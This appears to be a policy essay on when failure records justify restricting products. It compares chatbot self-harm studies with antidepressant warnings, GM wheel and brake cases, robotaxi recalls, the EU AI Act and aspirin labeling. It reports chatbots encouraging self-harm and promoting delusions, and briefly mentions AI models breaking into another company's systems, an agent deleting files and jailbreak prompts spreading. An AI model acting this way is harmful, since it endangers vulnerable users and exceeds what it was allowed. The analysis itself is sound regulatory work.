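*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. An AI model labeled the messages, and the researchers checked by hand every user message it flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed that 69 messages expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56.4% of these, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%, or about seven. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

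These figures are strong evidence that chatbots have encouraged self-harm in real conversations with people in crisis. They don't show how often this happens to ordinary users, since participants volunteered because of the harm and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions. The labels are also imperfect, matching the human majority about 78% of the time. The paper gives two inconsistent figures, 17% and 33.3%, for how often the chatbot encouraged violence when replying to violent messages.

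*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, turned such conversations into a test. It gave newer models 589 excerpts from 18 users' chats, each up to a given user message, and scored the next reply. The original chatbots had promoted delusions in 86.2% of their replies in these excerpts, while GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6% of its replies.

Much of that apparent improvement comes from how the researchers chose the excerpts. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it scored 50.3% when they ran it again, unrepaired, on the same material. The researchers had picked conversations that went badly, and a second attempt at an unusually bad conversation tends to go better. The fairer comparison is therefore between 50.3% and 15.6%, which is still a large improvement. A journalist who tests a new model on an old model's worst transcripts will run into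 the same problem.

Longer conversations also made the models worse at discouraging self-harm. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the history, the failure rate rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This gives some support to limits on session length, even though nobody knows why long histories have this effect. A limit will help only if the next session doesn't reload the old conversation.

### Comparisons, doses and trials

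Transcripts don't show whether users end up worse off, so researchers have also followed groups of users over time. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy social use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end. The researchers found only small indirect links. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the end spent less time with other people and had lower well-being.

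Chatbots may have displaced friends, or people who were losing friends may have turned to chatbots. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because it measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey. It also lost 63% of its participants and had no comparison group of people who had never used the service.

If a product causes harm, heavier users often suffer more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show this pattern for ChatGPT. The researchers asked 981 adults to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels.

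But the researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, and let them choose how long to chat. Growing loneliness might therefore have led to longer chats. The study also had no group that used no chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbots made people lonelier overall. Average loneliness fell slightly, perhaps because of the season.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, solved part of this problem by assigning people to chatbots at random, so lonely people could not choose the friendlier ones. They adjusted the activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. They then assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

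| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking versions, compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations end | 6.0 points higher out of 100 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher out of 100 |
| Emotional health | No difference (95% interval: −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations) |
| Social health | No clear difference (−0.02 to 0.10 standard deviations) |

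Relationship-seeking behavior therefore made people more attached without measurably changing their health. The researchers also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern they consider an early sign of dependency. They estimated one additional case for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When conversations were also about emotional topics, they estimated one for every 11.

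Attachment peaked at a moderately friendly setting and fell when the model became very eager. Someone who expected attachment to rise steadily with friendliness might have wrongly concluded from the fall that friendliness was not the cause. The typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to the setting with the strongest effects.

This is the best evidence so far on how friendly chatbots affect people in general, but it has little bearing on the worst cases. If relationship-seeking chatbots caused a psychiatric crisis in one user in 10,000, the expected number of crises in a trial of 2,028 people would be about 0.2. The participants were also adults, and they usually talked for five to ten minutes at a time.

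Other trials have found benefits, which a ban would also remove. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness for a while, about as well as talking to a human stranger did. But in another experiment, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer worked better than a chatbot. In a six-week study, students who had a wellness chatbot did better emotionally than students who did not.

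### The antidepressant warning of 2004

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the same difficulty separating a product's effects from its users' troubles when parents reported that antidepressants had made their children suicidal. Depressed teenagers are at higher risk of suicide with or without medication, so the reports alone were weak evidence that the drugs were the cause.

The FDA had randomized trials to draw on, which chatbot regulators lack. It pooled 24 short trials of nine antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. Specialists at Columbia University reclassified the possible suicidal events without knowing who had taken an antidepressant. About 4% of patients on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% on placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

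The difference of two percentage points amounts to one additional suicidal event for every 50 young people treated. In September 2004 the FDA's advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, and the agency ordered it the following month. In 2007 it extended the warning to adults up to age 24.

Nobody knew how the drugs could have this effect, and the mechanism is still not established. The drugs may make some patients restless, restore energy before they improve mood, or trigger mania in patients with undiagnosed bipolar disorder. The FDA did not need to choose among these theories, because comparison with the placebo groups had already accounted for the main alternative explanation, that the patients' illness was to blame.

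The warning still allowed doctors to prescribe the drugs, which seems proportionate given that the drugs also help. In 2007 Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues pooled 27 trials and estimated a smaller added risk, about one suicidal event per 143 patients. They also estimated that one in ten young patients treated for depression improved because of the drug.

Researchers still disagree about whether the warning did more harm than good. In 2007 Robert Gibbons and colleagues linked a fall in prescriptions to a 14% rise in the US youth suicide rate between 2003 and 2004. Critics replied that most of 2004 had passed before the warning appeared, and that prescriptions fell mainly afterward.

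In 2014 Christine Lu and colleagues used better data, from health plans covering millions of people. They estimated that antidepressant use among adolescents fell by about 31% relative to the earlier trend, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about 22%. They found no change in deaths by suicide. Critics objected that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts. In 2024 Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the stronger studies and concluded that the warnings had reduced needed care and preceded a rise in poisonings and suicides.

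The evidence against the warning comes from trends over time, which other events could have influenced. Randomized trials support the warning, but they measured suicidal thoughts and behavior over a few months, not deaths. I think the FDA was right to warn in 2004 given what it knew, but it probably underestimated how many families and doctors would treat the warning as a ban. A mild restriction can have a large *F* if people overreact to it, and anyone who puts an alarming label on chatbots should expect some users to give up help that was doing them good.

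### Is a harmful transcript enough?

No study has shown that chatbots raise the overall rate of suicide or psychosis, so it matters whether chat transcripts alone can justify restricting a chatbot.

Some people would say that a chatbot's behavior alone justifies restricting it, because encouraging a suicidal person is wrong whatever the statistics show. If a crisis line volunteer told a caller to go ahead with suicide, the manager would take the volunteer off the phones without first comparing death rates among callers and non-callers. Encouragement to self-harm also has no legitimate benefit, so users lose almost nothing of value if the block is accurate. By the inequality from the first section, even a very small probability of preventing a death is then enough to justify blocking it.

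Others would judge the product by its total effect. Suppose a chatbot talks 200 people a year out of suicide and encourages 20 others who then die. Withdrawing it would result in a net 180 more deaths a year. The 20 deaths would produce lawsuits and headlines, but most of the 200 people would never tell anyone, so a regulator who acted on transcripts alone would see only the evidence for withdrawal.

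This is a strong argument against withdrawing a chatbot but a weak one against correcting it, since a developer can try to prevent the 20 deaths and keep the 200 rescues. Any correction needs testing, though. Moore, Anthis and colleagues note that talking about suicidal feelings can help people, so a filter that ended every conversation at the first mention of suicide could prevent many of the rescues.

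Harmful transcripts therefore seem to me enough to justify blocking the harmful replies and requiring developers to test their models on long conversations with distressed users, but not banning all open-ended chat. Kirk and colleagues' trial supports an intermediate step, limiting features that make a chatbot act like a friend or partner, although the evidence comes from adults. New York's law is closer to this than Character.AI's ban was. In the company's defense, it mostly sold relationships with characters, so it may have been unable to remove those features and keep the product.

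New York's law applies only in that state, so researchers could test whether such limits work by comparing teenagers there with teenagers elsewhere. Researchers have until January 1 to collect baseline data for this comparison.

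## Truck wheels and driving software: failure records as legal proof

Since the late 1960s, US car-safety regulators have dealt with many reports of harm that have no agreed cause, as chatbot regulators do now. In 1975 a federal appeals court ruled that the government can prove a vehicle part defective by counting its failures, without explaining why it failed. Regulators now apply that rule to software that drives cars.

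### The wheels that broke

From 1960 to 1965, General Motors (GM) offered an optional three-piece wheel on its three-quarter-ton pickup trucks. About 200,000 trucks had some 810,000 of these wheels, and some of the wheels broke. In September 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote to the agency that is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about a broken wheel that had caused an injury, and the agency began to investigate.

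*United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (Leventhal, 1975), the appeals court's opinion, recounts a long argument about why the wheels failed. GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks, often with heavy campers. The agency's engineers examined broken wheels and found signs of manufacturing defects, a conclusion GM called "absolutely unfounded". The agency also calculated that 96% of the known failures had happened under loads below the wheel's design strength. But a short period of heavy overloading can start a crack that breaks the wheel much later under a normal load, which weakens that figure as evidence against GM's explanation.

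In 1969 GM warned 280,000 owners about overloading and offered free replacement wheels for trucks with campers or other special bodies, but it denied that the wheel was defective. In November 1970 the agency ordered GM to send defect notices to the remaining owners. GM refused, and the government sued.

In court the government's lawyers relied on sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures, rather than on metallurgy. A statistician estimated that contacting every owner known to have complained would have produced 707 statements reporting 1,503 failures. Even 1,503 failures would be less than 0.2% of the wheels. The trial judge ruled for the government, reasoning that a large number of failures is a defect regardless of the cause.

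### What the court held

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected both sides' definitions of a defect. GM wanted to count only failures on trucks that stayed within its weight limits. Judge Harold Leventhal answered that Congress meant to protect ordinary drivers, including careless ones, and quoted GM's lawyer as saying "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion".

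The court held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation. Normal operation includes owner abuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, but failures from ordinary age and wear don't count. If the part should last as long as the vehicle, as a wheel should, the government can establish a defect with a significant number of failures "without making any showing of cause". The maker can still win by proving that unforeseeable abuse or neglect caused the failures.

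"Significant" means only that the number of failures is more than trivial. Judges should consider the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, and how much the vehicle's safety depends on the part.

The court also said that the trial judge had gone too far in treating cause as irrelevant, since a wheel that collapses under four times its specified load isn't defective. Some of the government's own witnesses had described very heavy loads, including a truck that weighed 9,700 pounds in total, although GM rated trucks with these wheels at 5,500 to 6,700 pounds. The government had made no real effort to ask owners about loads, because on its theory the answer didn't matter. But a plate on every truck gave a maximum of 7,500 pounds, and many dealers had assured buyers that the wheels could carry large campers. The court sent the case back for a trial on whether GM should have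 foreseen the overloading.

The case therefore supports acting on a failure record when nobody has explained the failures, but it doesn't justify ignoring an explanation if there is one.

The wheel case is also a precedent for a mild restriction, since the order in dispute required GM to send letters, not to take trucks off the road. In 1974, while the case was under way, Congress made manufacturers repair such defects for free and let the agency order a provisional warning during a lawsuit. The provisional warning addressed the problem of delay, as the wheel case had already lasted more than five years. Free repair addressed owners' low response to recalls. According to a Senate report that Leventhal cites, 75% of owners responded when the manufacturer paid for the repair, compared with 7.6% in one case where GM refused to pay.

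### Who has to explain the failures

Under the ruling, the government must show that a significant number of wheels failed and that age and wear were not responsible. The court then presumes that the failures happened in normal use or under foreseeable abuse. GM must rebut that presumption with evidence, and it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Showing that some owners grossly overloaded their trucks isn't enough if a significant number of wheels also failed on other trucks.

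Without the presumption, the government would have to prove for every broken wheel that nobody had ever badly overloaded that truck. It could rarely prove this, and a manufacturer would benefit from knowing as little as possible about how its products fail.

Leventhal returned to this problem two years later in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), a D.C. Circuit case about the pitman arm, a steering part, in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. The majority relied on sales figures. GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for those Cadillacs as for models from adjacent years. When a pitman arm broke, the driver lost control of the car. GM responded by forecasting very few future injuries, based partly on the small number of accidents in its files. Leventhal dissented in part, but he agreed that GM should not win on that forecast. He thought the company should bear the burden of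 compiling the data because it could question its dealers and customers but had relied instead on a lack of complaints.

AI developers have an even larger advantage over outsiders. A customer can show that a coding agent deleted files, but the developer may have records of thousands of other sessions and can run the agent again under different instructions. Under the wheel rule, once customers had documented a significant number of deletions, the developer would have to show that the deletions came from uses it could not have foreseen.

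That would not require explaining the mechanism. GM could have defended itself with the loading histories of the broken wheels, without knowing how the metal cracked. An AI developer could use experiments on inputs and outputs to show under what conditions a failure occurs. The rule would still be hard on a developer that can't find those conditions despite an honest effort. But someone has to bear the consequences, and the developer chose to sell the product and is best placed to investigate it.

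### The X-cars and the limits of complaints

The same court set a limit on such proof in 1988. NHTSA had claimed that the rear wheels of GM's 1980 X-cars, a line of more than a million compacts, locked too early in braking and made the cars spin. Twelve drivers testified about such spins, 41 more gave depositions, and the agency said it had over 4,000 complaints that probably described the same problem. GM won at trial, and the court upheld the verdict in *United States v. General Motors Corporation. (Two Cases)* (Starr, 1988).

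Unlike the broken wheels in the earlier case, a skid is not necessarily a failure. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (Jackson, 1987), the trial judge explained that wheels can lock even when every part of the brakes works as intended, because the driver brakes too hard for the road. More than 80% of the reported skids were on wet, snowy or icy roads. The complaints were therefore circumstantial evidence of a defect, and the government had to show that the skids would not have happened in a car without one.

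Comparisons with other cars weakened the government's case. GM and NHTSA tested 302 X-cars and 528 competing cars, and the X-cars' brakes were at least as well balanced. No test reproduced what drivers had described. X-cars also had lower accident rates than various competing models.

GM had good reason to attribute the number of complaints to bad publicity. In January 1983 NHTSA gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, which an estimated 53 million people saw. The agency had staged the skid on a slippery surface and told the driver not to correct it, but it didn't tell the networks that. GM and NHTSA received more reports of skidding in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. In a sample of the complaints, 91% mentioned the bad publicity.

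Judge Kenneth Starr left the wheel decision in place. He wrote that complaints alone might be enough in another case, and that the government does not have to supply an engineering explanation. But a judge may count the lack of one against the government when the rest of its evidence is circumstantial. GM had to answer the complaints with evidence of other causes, but the government still had to persuade the court that the cars were defective.

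The court may still have missed something. GM alone had received about 700 complaints before the broadcast, and the trial judge conceded that the reasons for the high early rate might never be known. Two recalls had already removed the versions of the car that drew the most complaints, so the tests mainly cleared the remaining cars.

### Tesla

In enforcement guidance on automated driving, NHTSA (2016) extended the wheel rule to software, including that of fully self-driving vehicles. The agency says it can rely on a product's performance record to prove a defect when the root cause is unknown. If engineers do know the root cause of a software hazard, that is enough to prove a defect, even if nothing has failed yet.

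NHTSA's largest case against a driver-assistance system depended on foreseeable misuse, much as the wheel case did. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises, did too little to keep drivers attentive. The agency had reviewed 956 crashes, and in April 2024 it reported that foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal ones. It also opened a new investigation into whether Tesla's software update had solved the problem. The agency knew enough about the cause to seek a remedy, because it knew that drivers were trusting the system too much. It didn't need to know how the software recognized, or failed to recognize, a parked fire truck.

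Less is known about Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, which also requires a supervising driver. NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million cars in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened a second investigation, of 2.88 million cars, into traffic violations such as running red lights. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), from China's Xinhua news agency (新华社), cites 58 reports at that point, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a car entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, a stage at which the agency has not found a defect or identified a cause.

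*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes further deaths in crashes where one of the two systems was reportedly on. This doesn't show that the software caused the deaths, and redactions in the federal records make it hard for outsiders to judge whether it did. Under the reasoning in the pitman arm case, the missing information should count against whoever holds it.

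NHTSA opens files on much weaker evidence than this. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition about roughly 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, with four supporting reports and no crashes. On October 9 the agency began evaluating whether to grant the petition, a step that places little burden on Tesla.

A petition that the agency denied on December 4, 2026 had the opposite weakness. It offered an explanation but no matching failure record. The petitioner argued that an electronics flaw could make Teslas accelerate on their own, and wanted a recall of about 2.2 million cars. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that the agency found "no basis to correlate" that theory with the incidents and thought the likely cause was driver error, such as pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. Like the X-car skids, a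 sudden surge forward can happen when every part of the car is working properly.

Driver error doesn't always clear a manufacturer, since drivers' mistakes can be as foreseeable as the overloading of trucks. A separate petition made that argument, claiming that Tesla's controls make it easier to press the wrong pedal. NHTSA had denied that petition in March.

### Cruise and Waymo

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can act faster than NHTSA because driverless cars need its permit to operate in the state. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect.

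The DMV knew what the car had done but not why. Cruise explained two weeks later, when it recalled 950 cars. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and responded by pulling over. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Knowing the cause was enough to repair the software, but it did not restore the permits, because the DMV had a second reason for suspending them. It accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology and of at first withholding the video of the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Cruise later hired a law firm, which found that Cruise's staff had not told the officials about the dragging. Cruise never resumed driverless rides in California, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

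One crash is stronger evidence about Cruise's software than it would be about a type of truck wheel, because every Cruise car ran essentially the same software and would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. The DMV also depended on Cruise for an honest account of its cars. Once it doubted that account, it had good reason to suspend the permits before anyone could explain the software's behavior.

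Waymo's case in 2026 is a better example of acting on repeated failures. In June the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). On November 5 three more entered a closed section of Highway 101 south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a different freeway.

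The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had involved no injuries or collision, but it paused freeway rides in its other markets too. The California halt was Waymo's second that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

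Waymo then filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes and reports that the company had no final fix. The cars were still off the freeways in late November, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* says that California's restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

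The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* recounts that Waymo publicly described the cause as little more than "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane. The earlier measures had not worked, so the DMV had reason to doubt any new explanation until the cars' behavior confirmed it. The restriction was also narrow. Waymo's cars could still carry passengers on city streets, so a false alarm would probably have led mostly to longer trips.

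### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act gives authorities similar powers over AI systems in general. National authorities supervise most systems, and the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, the kind used in chatbots. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026.

| Article | What it covers | Ground for acting | What authorities can seek |
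|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | An evaluation finds that the system breaks the Act's rules | Correction, withdrawal or recall; a ban or restriction if the operator does too little |
| 82 | High-risk systems that follow the Act's rules | The system still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest | Measures that remove the risk |
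| 93 | General-purpose AI models | Action is "necessary and appropriate"; a request for risk mitigation also needs "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk after an evaluation | Compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

None of the three requires the authority to explain what caused the danger. Article 79 requires a finding that the system breaks a rule, which is a legal reason rather than a technical one. Article 82 requires only a finding of risk, so it is closest to the wheel rule. The Act borrows its definition of risk from EU product law, and that definition covers "reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", much as Leventhal's definition of a defect does.

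Article 93 is the loosest as written, since it sets no separate test for withdrawing a model. The Commission requests the withdrawal, but it can fine a provider that refuses. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can also ask for access to it, including the source code. It may therefore look for internal evidence, but it doesn't have to find any before it acts.

The Act also puts part of the burden of explanation on companies. After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system has to investigate and assess the risk. It must report the incident once it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in most cases no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. This link is between the system and the harm, so the provider doesn't have to trace what happened inside the model.

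If a system isn't high-risk and breaks none of the Act's rules, neither Article 79 nor Article 82 allows an authority to withdraw it, however many failures users report. Other product-safety law might allow a withdrawal.

### Where the comparison with wheels breaks down

Truck wheels fail more or less independently, so last year's failures are a fair guide to next year's. But an AI model's failures can be closely linked. If someone publishes a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, the number of failures can go from zero to thousands in a day. When failures are linked this way, a low failure rate is poor evidence of safety, and a regulator who waits for a significant number of failures may act only after the harm has occurred.

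A single failure is also more informative in shared software than in wheels. Metal and workmanship vary, so the other wheels may be sound when one breaks. But if testers can reproduce a model's failure, every copy of that version has the same weakness. The developer can often repair all the copies at once, so a recall may cost much less than replacing 810,000 wheels.

A model's failures also depend on who is using it and why. Attackers search for prompts that make a model dangerous, whereas no truck owner tried to hurt others by searching for the exact load that would break a wheel. Foreseeable abuse counts against the maker under the wheel rule, and jailbreaking is among the easiest kinds of abuse to foresee. A literal reading of the rule would make nearly every leading model defective.

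The court's other criteria prevent that result, because judges also consider the failure rates of comparable products and whether the risk is unreasonable given the cost of reducing it. Those criteria support the comparison Anthropic made when it ran Amazon's tasks on rival models, and they support restricting a model where its failures are concentrated. Leventhal noted that a part might be defective in police cars but not in family cars, because police drive differently. By the same reasoning, a regulator could restrict a model in long conversations with teenagers, or as an agent with permission to delete files, without restricting its other uses.

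The distinction between a broken wheel and a skid carries over best. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, or when a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user to self-harm, the behavior was plainly a failure, and a record of such events is strong evidence even without an explanation of the cause. A suicide after months of chatting and Fable 5's repair of software flaws are more like skids, because neither is plainly a failure of the model. In such cases, a regulator needs to compare the reports with those for other products or other users before drawing much from their number, and should expect that number to jump after a well-publicized lawsuit.

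## Aspirin and Reye's syndrome: the cost of waiting for better evidence

Reye's syndrome is a rare illness that damages children's brains and livers. Many of the victims had taken aspirin, but so had most other children with a fever, so reports of individual cases were weak evidence against the drug. By 1982, researchers had linked aspirin to the syndrome in four small studies that compared children who had it with other children who had been feverish. The US government proposed a warning label that September, withdrew the proposal two months later to wait for better evidence, and didn't require the label until 1986.

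Reye's syndrome usually begins as a child is recovering from influenza or chickenpox. It starts with severe vomiting and lethargy and can progress quickly to convulsions and coma. According to Judge J. Skelly Wright's opinion in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Commissioner Food & Drug Administration* (1984), a lawsuit over the delay, there were 600 to 1,200 US cases a year, and 20% to 30% of them were fatal.

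### Four small studies

A case-control study starts with people who have a disease (the cases), finds similar people who don't (the controls), and compares what the two groups did beforehand. In the Reye's studies, the controls were children who had recently had a similar infection without developing the syndrome, and interviewers asked which medicines each child had taken. *Reye's syndrome and salicylate use* (Starko, Ray and colleagues, 1980) reported the first such study, from Arizona. *Aspirin as a Risk Factor in Reye's Syndrome* (Waldman, Hall and colleagues, 1982) reported two from Michigan. The federal Centers for Disease Control published the Ohio results in a bulletin, *Reye Syndrome* (1980).

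| Study | Cases who took aspirin | Controls who took aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 7 of 7 | 8 of 16 |
| Ohio, 1978–80 | 95 of 98 | 114 of 160 |
| Michigan, 1979–80 | 24 of 25 | 34 of 46 |
| Michigan, 1980–81 | 12 of 12 | 13 of 29 |

The Arizona and Ohio figures include other salicylates, the family of drugs to which aspirin belongs.

In Ohio, 95 cases had taken aspirin and 3 had not, odds of about 32 to 1. Among the controls, 114 had taken it and 46 had not, odds of about 2.5 to 1, for an odds ratio of about 13. For a disease this rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, the factor by which aspirin multiplies a child's chance of getting the disease. After adjusting for fever, headache and sore throat, the Ohio researchers estimated a relative risk of 11.3, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 47.5. The interval is wide because only three cases had not taken aspirin.

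Researchers could study chatbots in the same way, by asking whether people hospitalized with a first episode of psychosis had used them more than similar people who stayed well.

### Objections to the studies

Critics had reasonable objections. The parents of a child in a coma may go over the previous week more carefully than other parents, and so remember giving more aspirin. Sicker children also tend to get more medicine. And if parents gave aspirin for the first symptoms of Reye's syndrome, the disease would have led to the aspirin use.

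The researchers had partial answers to all three objections. If the parents of children with Reye's syndrome had remembered better, they should have reported more of every medicine, but in Ohio they reported acetaminophen (the drug in Tylenol) only half as often as other parents did. In Michigan, the difference in aspirin use remained when the researchers compared children with similar fevers. And all 95 Ohio children with the syndrome who took aspirin had taken some before the vomiting that usually marks its start. Any one study could still have been wrong, but for the link to aspirin to be false, studies in three states would all have had to err in the same direction.

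### A label proposed and withdrawn

The CDC advised parents in November 1980 to be cautious about giving aspirin to children with viral illnesses. A year later, a panel of outside experts told the agency that children with chickenpox or probable influenza should avoid aspirin when possible. In June 1982, a committee of the American Academy of Pediatrics concluded that there was a "high probability" that aspirin contributed to Reye's syndrome. The committee acknowledged that it was making its recommendation "with less than absolute proof", a passage that a British member of Parliament later read into the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1986). Also that June, Health Secretary Richard Schweiker ordered the FDA to require a label, and he signed the proposed rule on September 20.

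Aspirin makers had been fighting the warnings since January. That month, representatives of Schering-Plough, which made a children's aspirin, threatened to sue the academy over an item in its newsletter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aspirin-Reye's Chronology* (1987). In November the academy's executive board asked the government to delay the label until researchers had more conclusive evidence. The Committee on the Care of Children, a group with funding from Schering-Plough and another aspirin maker, suggested in a letter to the president and other officials that it had persuaded the academy to change its position. Schweiker withdrew the rule on November 18 and called for new studies.

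*Aspirin Warning*, a 1982 MacNeil/Lehrer Report television program, described "some noted pediatricians" as strongly opposed to the label because they thought the studies were flawed. Accounts differ on the White House budget office's role. The Los Angeles Times chronology quotes Jim Tozzi, then an official there, as telling the FDA, "You have not made your case." But the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness's *Tozzi Response To Post Article on Reye's Syndrome* (2011) denies that Tozzi rejected the rule and attributes its withdrawal to Schweiker.

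The government kept warning parents by other means, but less forcefully. In October 1983, after a meeting with the industry, officials put 470,000 pamphlets for supermarkets into storage. The original text said that giving aspirin to a child with a viral illness was unwise in most cases. The revised version included a question about whether parents should avoid aspirin for flu symptoms, and the answer began, "Not necessarily."

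In July 1984 the D.C. Circuit, the court that had decided the truck wheel case, declined to order a label because the FDA had not finished considering the question. It told the trial court to decide whether the FDA's delay was unreasonable. Judge Wright wrote that "All scientific evidence in the record points to a link" and was troubled by signs that industry pressure had caused the reversal.

### The better study

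A federal task force designed a new study to address the objections to the first four. In its pilot phase, in early 1984, researchers compared 30 cases with 145 controls. *Public Health Service Study on Reye's Syndrome and Medications* (1985) reported an odds ratio of 16.1, with a lower 95% limit of 4.6, and differences in the severity of the earlier illness did not explain it.

In January 1985, Schweiker's successor, Margaret Heckler, asked manufacturers to add warnings voluntarily. Some manufacturers advised parents on their new labels to consult a doctor but did not mention Reye's syndrome. In March 1986, the FDA required a specific warning that children and teenagers should not take aspirin for chickenpox or flu symptoms before asking a doctor about Reye's syndrome. The warning did not state that aspirin caused the disease.

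The main study struggled to find enough cases because the disease was disappearing, partly because of the warnings. Researchers at 70 hospitals had planned to enroll at least 100 cases, but in 17 months they found only 33 that met their criteria. The president of the Aspirin Foundation, an industry group, asked them to continue until they had 200, but the lead researcher estimated that finding even 100 would take at least six years. The researchers stopped and again reported a high odds ratio.

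In *New epidemiologic evidence confirming that bias does not explain the aspirin/Reye's syndrome association* (1989), a Yale team tested five possible sources of bias, including faulty memory and doctors' readiness to diagnose the syndrome, and found that none could explain the link. Of the 24 cases, 88% had taken aspirin, compared with 17% of the 48 controls. The odds ratio was 35, with a confidence interval from 4.2 to 288.

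The later research addressed the critics' objections better than the first studies could. But the pilot study's estimate was well inside the interval from the original Ohio study, and it supported the same warning that Schweiker had signed in 1982.

### What the delay cost

*Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* (Belay, Bresee and colleagues, 1999) reports 555 cases in children in 1980, the peak year. The count fell to an average of just under 100 a year in 1985 and 1986, no more than 36 a year from 1987 to 1993, and no more than two a year from 1994 to 1997.

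Most of the fall in Reye's syndrome cases came before aspirin carried a warning label, although Devra Davis and Patricia Buffler, in a 1992 article in *The Lancet*, credited labeling with reducing deaths. Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and Kahn (1992), in *Effects of Professional and Media Warnings About the Association Between Aspirin Use*, found that the sustained decline began around 1982, when newspapers and medical journals started covering the link heavily. Many parents heard about the danger from the news or from their doctors, partly because the fight over the label kept it in the news. The delay in labeling therefore did the most harm to families these warnings had not reached.

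Public Citizen, the campaign group that had sued the FDA, told Congress in March 1985 that more than 610 children had developed the syndrome since the beginning of 1982 and that 175 of them had died. A label could not have saved all of them, because some fell ill before any label could have reached the shops, a few had not taken aspirin, and some parents would have ignored a warning. If a label would have prevented a third of the deaths, nearly 60 of these children died because of the delay. The true number could be several times higher, because reporting was voluntary and the court's figure of 600 to 1,200 cases a year far exceeds the number reported.

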